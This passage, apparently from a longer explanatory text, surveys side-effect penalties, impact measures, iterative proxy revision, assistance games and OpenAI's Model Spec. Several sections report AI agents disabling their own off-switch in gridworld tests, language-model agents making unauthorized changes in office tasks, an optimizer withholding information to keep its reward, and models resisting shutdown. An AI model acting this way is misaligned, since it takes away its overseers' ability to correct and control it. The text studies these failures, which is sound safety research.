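Here d measures how far the world is from a *baseline*, the state chosen for comparison, and β is the penalty for each unit of that distance.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot penalized for departing from it would also resist natural changes and people's actions. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the robot had never acted. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would follow if the robot did nothing at this one step, whatever it had done before.

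Krakovna and colleagues tested baselines on two puzzles with a conveyor belt. In one, the robot has to take a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. In the other, the belt carries sushi to a diner, and the robot has a task elsewhere.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each puzzle lasts ten steps and the task is worth 10 points. If the robot leaves the belt alone, the vase breaks or the diner eats the sushi at step 3. If the robot rescues the vase and then puts it back, the vase breaks at step 5. Under the first two baselines, the robot loses a point for each step at which the vase or sushi differs from its condition in the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, it loses a point for each action that changes what finally happens to the object.

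| What the robot does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and stops | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Leaves the sushi for the diner | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Takes the sushi off the belt | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Under the starting-state baseline, the robot scores best by taking the diner's food, because uneaten sushi matches the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Under the inaction baseline, the robot collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back to break, because it would have broken if the robot had done nothing. This behaviour is called *offsetting*. Only the stepwise baseline gives the highest score to the right behaviour in both puzzles.

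But the stepwise baseline fails in a case from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. Under the scoring in the table, it would even lose another point for closing the door, because doing so saves the vase.

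Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the robot should undo side effects of the steps it took towards its goal, such as opening the door, but not the result people wanted, such as a rescued vase. One proposal is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the robot for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that the robot would then have a reason to avoid being switched off.

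### How much has changed?

Some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. If a penalty depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, it reaches its maximum when the first egg breaks. The robot could then break a hundred vases without increasing the penalty.

*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, counts how many options the robot has destroyed. Let R(x; y) be the ease of getting from state x to state y. It is γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps, where γ is at most 1, and zero if there is no route. The penalty is

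d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

This is the average loss in how easily the robot can reach each possible state. States that have become easier to reach don't offset the loss.

Suppose a room contains three vases and γ is 1, so that distance doesn't matter. There are eight combinations of broken and intact vases, and at first the robot can reach them all. Breaking one vase leaves four within reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. Each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before.

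*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, considers goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent several auxiliary rewards that are not part of its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could earn from reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty for the action is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

This is the total change, up or down, in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

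R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The division keeps the penalty on a similar scale from one situation to another.

The auxiliary goals don't have to describe what people value. A robot that wrecks a factory's equipment becomes worse at making every kind of widget, so almost any goal involving widgets can be used to detect the damage. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five randomly generated goals were enough. But both measures are based on what the agent can still do, so they may not penalize a harm that leaves its options unchanged, such as reading someone's private letters.

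### Results in simulated worlds

The first tests used gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves between squares. In one, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, and the agent can't get it back out. Krakovna and colleagues scored the safe route 1 and the harmful one 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did one with a penalty based only on returning to the baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1. They also did well on the sushi and vase puzzles with the stepwise baseline, but scored 0 on the sushi puzzle with the starting-state baseline.

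Turner and colleagues tested agents on five puzzles. An ordinary agent behaved well in two, an agent using relative reachability with an inaction baseline in three, and an agent using attainable utility preservation in all five. In one puzzle, the agent could disable its own off-switch. Disabling it preserves abilities the agent would otherwise lose, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage the agent from doing so. Turner and colleagues therefore also penalize gains in ability.

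*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which patterns of cells live and die according to simple rules, and judged that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, which has billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary reward that a program generated. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers counted disturbances to green cells, which did not affect its score. The table compares this agent with one trained without the penalty.

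| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |

The researchers suspect that reward sometimes rose because the penalty helped the agent learn. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects on two of the three tasks without random growth, but reduced the reward. With random growth, an agent trained with this cruder penalty usually earned no reward. Under attainable utility preservation, the agent stopped moving when the researchers made λ large enough.

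### What should a change cost?

Useful work changes the world, so a penalty on change has to be weak enough to allow the work and strong enough to prevent harm. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of penalties that do both may be very narrow. A developer who starts with a strong penalty and relaxes it step by step could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm.

In the school example, no constant penalty per hour singles out the best plan, which is to move six hours. Suppose the head teacher loses β points for each hour taken from the original 16 untested hours. Each hour moved also gains one point, so the head teacher moves none at β = 1.1 and all 16 at β = 0.9. The penalty has only replaced an omission with a wrong weight, because at β = 0.9 the objective ranks timetables exactly as x + 0.9y did.

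A penalty that increases with each additional hour moved can do better. If the total penalty for moving m hours is βm², the head teacher stops at m = 1/(2β), which is six hours when β is 1/12. But to choose 1/12, the ministry would have to know how many hours it wanted the school to move.

Small effects can also add up. After ten broken vases, the relative reachability penalty for breaking the eleventh is only about 0.0005. The penalty can never exceed β in a single step, so an optimizer will accept it if the gain is large enough. Several agents can also avoid the penalty together. If two robots are each about to drain the same tank, the water will be gone even if one of them holds back, so neither is penalized. The budget that Amodei and colleagues proposed would not help with the two robots, but it would help with large gains, because it limits total change however much the optimizer stands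 to gain, just as the cap on sulphur emissions limited the total emitted.

Better prediction can make the problem worse. In a chaotic world, even walking across a room eventually changes the weather, so an agent that could predict this would find that every action leads to a very different future from inaction. A strong penalty on those differences would stop it from acting, while a weak one might not distinguish a shifted breeze from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues suggest that developers could describe the world more coarsely, or compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures. In 2021 they knew of no method that used the second approach.

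### Changes people want

Some attributes left out of the objective ought to improve. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that, while doing its job, discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air with no downside. A penalty on all change would discourage this. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, which leaves more room for improvement. But a penalty of that kind also allowed agents to disable their off-switch.

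Doing nothing can be harmful too. If a self-driving car's baseline is to stop steering on a winding road, the default outcome is a crash, so the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Krakovna and colleagues reply in their 2020 paper that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what is safe, and is meant to avoid blaming the agent for events it didn't cause. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect the passengers. Lindner and colleagues think such systems need a baseline that experts know to be safe, which means designing one for each kind of task.

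Their example of a chemical plant raises a more basic problem. An agent maximizes production, with a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One process releases a little toxic waste and another releases more waste, all of it harmless oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic process. Changing the penalty's strength doesn't help, because it treats all waste alike. Developers could choose auxiliary goals that depend on toxicity, but they would then be describing what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

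### Language-model agents

Language models can supply some of these judgements. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have an agent choose the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score, each qᵢ is a rating from a weaker model, and a₀ is a cautious default. In a text adventure game, this reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% at a similar reward. The default was the available action with the fewest violations, so the method still relied on a list of harms.

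Other safeguards work from outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes software that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. It also describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though these are only advisory.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents change things nobody asked them to change. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with a list of permitted changes for each task. In one task, a user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four models also added a comment to a related ticket. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

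Many of these errors came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked which email or meeting the user meant. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Most of these changes weren't the sacrifices the argument predicts, since commenting on a ticket doesn't help an agent answer an email. People also disagreed about what a request permits. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28.

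Lindner and colleagues had suggested that an agent could treat a large penalty as a reason to consult its designer. The office study tested a simple version of this by telling three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52–71%, but task completion fell by 13–17 percentage points. Completion fell further on clear requests, by about 22–27 points, because the study automatically counted ambiguous ones as complete. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so stopping to ask could count as failure even when a user would have quickly said yes.

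## Can people repair the objective as they go?

People can repair an incomplete objective while an optimizer pursues it if they notice the omission in time and can still change the objective. Dantzig could repair the objective of his diet program because he saw each menu before he ate it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that developers should design objectives through ongoing interaction with the system, and they extend their model to find out when this works.

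### A model with regular checks

In the extended model, a person checks on the optimizer at fixed intervals. At each check, the person sees every state so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or stops the optimizer, which leaves the state as it is. The original model is the special case in which the person keeps the first proxy forever.

Checks alone don't guarantee any benefit. Proposition 3 covers the worst case, in which the optimizer does as much harm as it can between two checks while still raising its proxy. The recommender could gain a tiny amount of revenue while cutting diversity enormously, and its proxy would still rise. Against such an optimizer, a person can't guarantee a better result than stopping it immediately and gaining nothing. More frequent checks could make the loss smaller but couldn't turn it into a gain.

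Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimizer is *efficient*, which means it moves to a state only if no less disruptive one is available. A less disruptive state is a feasible one that has at least as high a proxy value, changes at least one attribute by less, and changes no attribute by more. An efficient recommender may still take resources from diversity, but it must put them all toward revenue or quality. It also uses up any slack before it lowers diversity or well-being.

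Real systems aren't always efficient in this sense, as the unrequested ticket comments in the office study show.

### Choosing what to optimize next

Theorem 3 describes a proxy that is safe for a short distance when it can include only J attributes. The person should choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where another unit of resource would do the most good, and weigh them as true utility does when the other attributes stay at their current values. If every attribute in the proxy is strictly more sensitive than every attribute outside it, any small efficient step that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

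In the recommender, revenue and quality start with the higher sensitivity, 1/6 compared with 1/12, so they form the first proxy. Sensitivities change as the state changes, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only near the current state.

Proposition 4 joins these short steps together. At each check, the person recalculates the sensitivities and chooses a new proxy if necessary. Utility keeps rising as long as the optimizer can't leave the safe neighbourhood before the next check. The furthest it can go is its maximum speed times the time between checks, so a faster optimizer needs more frequent supervision.

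Suppose the recommender raises revenue and quality by 0.5 each per day and, once it has used up the slack, takes resources equally from diversity and well-being.

| Day | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

Someone who checks every four days finds all four sensitivities equal on day 4 and stops the optimizer at the best state. Someone who checks every eight days finds the site worse than it was at the start. Someone who checks every three days sees on day 3 that revenue and quality are still the more sensitive pair, keeps the proxy, and finds on day 6 that the optimizer has gone too far. The safe neighbourhood shrinks as the sensitivities approach one another, so an interval that was short enough at first may later be too long.

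On day 8, stopping the optimizer would leave utility at 16. The person could instead make diversity and well-being the new proxy, and the optimizer would begin to restore them. No damage in the model is permanent, so a later objective can always reverse an earlier mistake. A real community may not recover so easily, because users who left because the site made them unhappy may not return when the ranking improves.

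This method can also get stuck before it reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes and the site is at (3, 3, 3, 8.54), which uses the whole budget. The first three attributes are equally sensitive, so if the person puts two of them in the proxy, the optimizer may take resources from the third instead of the fourth, which would lower utility. Utility is about 17.5, well below 20, but Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee a safe next step.

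### Two attributes at a time

Proposition 5 solves this problem by combining regular checks with the freezing described earlier. At each check, the person puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the optimizer holds all the others fixed. The optimizer can then take resources only from the attribute where they do the least good. The table shows what happens with the recommender if each pair of attributes reaches its best split before the next check.

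| Pair in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 |
| Revenue and diversity | (5.24, 3, 5.24, 6) | 19.49 |
| Quality and well-being | (5.24, 4.74, 5.24, 4.74) | 19.97 |
| Revenue and quality | (5, 5, 5.24, 4.74) | 19.99 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process always approaches the best possible utility if true utility is concave and the cost function is convex. Roughly, this means that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the last and takes at least as much of the resource to produce. Utility rises from step to step but can't rise without bound, so it approaches a limit. At that limit, every attribute must be equally sensitive, meaning that a unit of resource does equal good wherever it is used, and the budget must be exhausted. Otherwise,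 changing some pair of attributes could still produce an improvement. Under the concavity and convexity assumptions, no feasible state is better than one that meets these two conditions.

Checking late is less dangerous here than in the previous method. Nothing outside the pair can change, so once the optimizer reaches the pair's best split, it gains nothing by going further.

But the proof doesn't account for floors. If the least sensitive attribute is already at its floor, it has no resources to give up, so the person has to pair the most sensitive attribute with another one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that the method needs an optimizer that is efficient and can leave the omitted attributes alone, both of which are hard to achieve.

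### What the person would have to know

Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent harm, but objects that doing so requires the knowledge people lacked when they chose the proxy. Different attributes matter most in different states, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also measure true utility to calculate the attributes' sensitivities. The optimizer has to hold the omitted attributes fixed, even if nobody can measure them. Neth questions why people who could do all this would use a proxy at all.

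People may be able to measure an attribute occasionally even when measuring it constantly is impractical. A website can survey its users about community well-being twice a year, but not before every ranking decision. People also don't need to put a number on true utility as a whole. If the proxy has two attributes, they only need to know which attributes are the most and least sensitive and how to trade one off against the other. But this doesn't help with an attribute that nobody can measure or has thought of.

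Neth also points out that the result assumes the compactness condition, which excludes any utility function with a lower limit. This objection is weaker than the others because replacing x + y with the sigmoid multiplies all the sensitivities in a given state by the same factor, so the person would choose the same pairs and end at the same state.

Neth also suggests using several proxies at once and making sure the optimizer does well on all of them. This would catch more omissions than a single proxy, but an attribute that affects none of the proxies would remain unprotected.

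### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule, which he calls *chill optimization*. People choose the best proxy they can, start the optimizer, and stop it if true utility begins to fall. They then look for a better proxy and repeat. They need to know only whether the world is getting better or worse, not how good it is, and they don't need to measure every attribute.

The rule guarantees less than Proposition 5 does. It may never reach the best state, and it can leave people slightly worse off than when they started if utility falls from the beginning. But it prevents a long decline. If the person in the recommender example noticed immediately when utility began to fall, the site would stop just after day 4, with utility still close to 20.

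The first difficulty Neth identifies is delay. If the person learned each day's utility four days late, they would not see the day 4 peak until day 8, when utility had already fallen to 16. The delay can be much longer. Cow fertility in America had declined for decades before breeders gave it its own weight in the national index in 2003.

The person also has to know why things are getting worse. An unrelated scandal might make a site's users unhappy and lead its owners to stop a useful optimizer. An unrelated improvement might hide the harm an optimizer is doing. Most optimizers have no comparison group like Minnesota's unselected Holsteins.

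Finally, people have to be able to stop the optimizer. Governments may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target. AI systems might resist being switched off, and Neth notes some evidence of this in language models, although it is unclear how much is role-play. He still thinks it is probably easier to build a system that accepts being switched off than to find the best proxy for every state.

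A system might also interfere before anyone decides to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot that predicts people may rewrite its reward could withhold information from them to preserve the original. In the recommender, the proxy reaches 14.1 if nobody intervenes but only 10 if the person stops at the best state. An optimizer that planned for the checks would therefore gain 4.1 by hiding the fall in diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility because the person sees every state and the optimizer pursues each proxy as if it were permanent. They do say their solution depends on the optimizer not hindering people's ability to change the proxy.

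### Treating the objective as evidence

So far, a person has had to discover what the objective leaves out. Another approach is to build a system that treats its objective as incomplete.

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that designers choose a reward because it works in the situations they have in mind. The reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. In one example, designers write a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. A robot that took the reward literally would act as if the designers didn't care about lava. A robot using inverse reward design treats the value of lava as unknown and, if it plans cautiously, goes around.

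The same reasoning could apply to the school. Suppose the ministry first used its test-score objective in a pilot school where the law fixed the hours of discussion. The objective would have worked there whether or not discussion mattered. A head teacher elsewhere might therefore think it equally likely that true utility is √x or √x + √y. Maximizing the average, √x + 0.5√y, leaves four hours a week for discussion. If discussion does matter, this gives a utility of 6.0, compared with 4.5 from taking the objective literally.

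An *assistance game* also lets the system learn more as it works. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act to maximize the same reward. The person knows the reward, but the assistant has to infer it from the person's behaviour, so it has a reason to ask questions. In the school example, the head teacher can expect a utility of 5.0 by guessing and 5.4 by first asking the ministry whether discussion matters, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces utility by less than 0.4.

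Uncertainty can also give a system a reason to accept being stopped. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed this in a 2017 model called the off-switch game. In an invented example, a plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6. If the system goes ahead, it can expect −1. If it lets a person with perfect judgement decide, it can expect 2, because the person will block the plan if it is harmful. But suppose the system is 95% sure that the plan is good, and the person misjudges one plan in ten. The system can then expect 3.5 by going ahead and about 3.4 by letting the person decide. So this reason to accept being stopped disappears if the system becomes too confident or the person makes too many mistakes.

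*AssistanceZero* reports that most early assistance games had about ten or fewer possible values for the reward's parameters and involved goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Its own game, in which an assistant helps someone build in the video game *Minecraft*, has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, as many as there are ways to fill 400 positions with ten types of block. The trained assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish their buildings.

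A person and an assistant can share a goal and still cooperate poorly. Suppose a user never complains because the assistant ignores complaints, and the assistant ignores complaints because it has never learned anything useful from them. Neither can improve the situation by changing alone. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. It proposes learning methods for a simpler class, communication games, in which one player's strategy changes more slowly than the other's. *AssistanceZero* performs well in practice but has no proof that it plays optimally.

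When these methods work, the system notices a possible omission before it acts, so there is no harm to undo. Designers no longer have to know which attributes matter, but the system can consider only the possibilities that they gave it or that it can represent. Every goal in the *Minecraft* game is something to build, so the assistant couldn't learn that a user was building for fun and didn't want the work finished quickly. If a system gives zero probability to the idea that discussion matters, no evidence can raise that probability.

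### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers of language models often plan to revise the reward. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, a developer can delay release to write a more complete reward, or release the system sooner and learn from its use. Waiting makes more sense when mistakes would be serious or irreversible.

In repeated feedback training, developers collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Raters then see some of the unfamiliar answers that the previous round of optimization produced. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the language model can move before raters look at it again.

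In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether overoptimization shrinks over four rounds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger "gold" reward model replaced human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

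Overoptimization shrank over successive rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences when each round restarted from the original language model. For most methods, the improvement slowed after the third round, and none of the methods the researchers tried eliminated overoptimization. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, but each new reward model took longer to train.

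Wolf and colleagues also tested whether further training could repair an overoptimized model. Starting each round again from the original language model was the most reliable approach. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it became overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier and later models gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst cases. These models were small, but the result suggests that developers should keep earlier versions to return to.

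Raters can notice an omission only when developers collect new comparisons, and only if the answers reveal it. In this experiment, the gold model was given the same text as the proxies, so the results don't show whether repetition helps with consequences that raters can't see. Repeating the same comparisons would still give those consequences no weight. Developers would have to change what raters see, as Liang and colleagues did when they told customers how a purchase had turned out.

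### Revising a written specification

Developers can also revise the document that describes what they want. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change. Most revisions respond to public feedback, problems that staff find in testing, changes in policy, or new products and abilities. Some gaps become visible only after release, because unusual situations arise once very many people use a model. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to clarify it.

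OpenAI released a major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec's five central values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following relevant social norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly proposed that AI systems use a community's norms to fill gaps in their rewards.

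Under the revised Model Spec, the model should look for omissions in its instructions but not settle them alone. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users didn't anticipate, and that a model undermines people's control if it privately decides what they "really" want. For example, the model can point out that someone may later regret sending an angry email, but that person still decides whether to send it. A user can then correct an incomplete request within seconds, before any harm occurs.

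KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec, under which models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. If models behave this way, people can keep revising the models' objectives, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution requires.

Revision can also introduce new omissions. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed sections telling models to love humanity and be curious, and argues that these were more than matters of style. OpenAI also changed its rule about controlling side effects so that users can override it, though this may make little practical difference.

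Changing the document doesn't by itself change how a model behaves. If the education ministry added curiosity to its mission statement but still judged the head teacher by test scores, the timetable would stay the same. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months, and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or miss unusual situations. A model may also behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI has published a set of tests to track differences between the Spec and its models' behaviour, but each covers only a small number of examples.

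An omission can persist after developers have identified it and written it down. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It could restore the earlier model within days, but it could not reverse decisions people had already made on the withdrawn model's advice.
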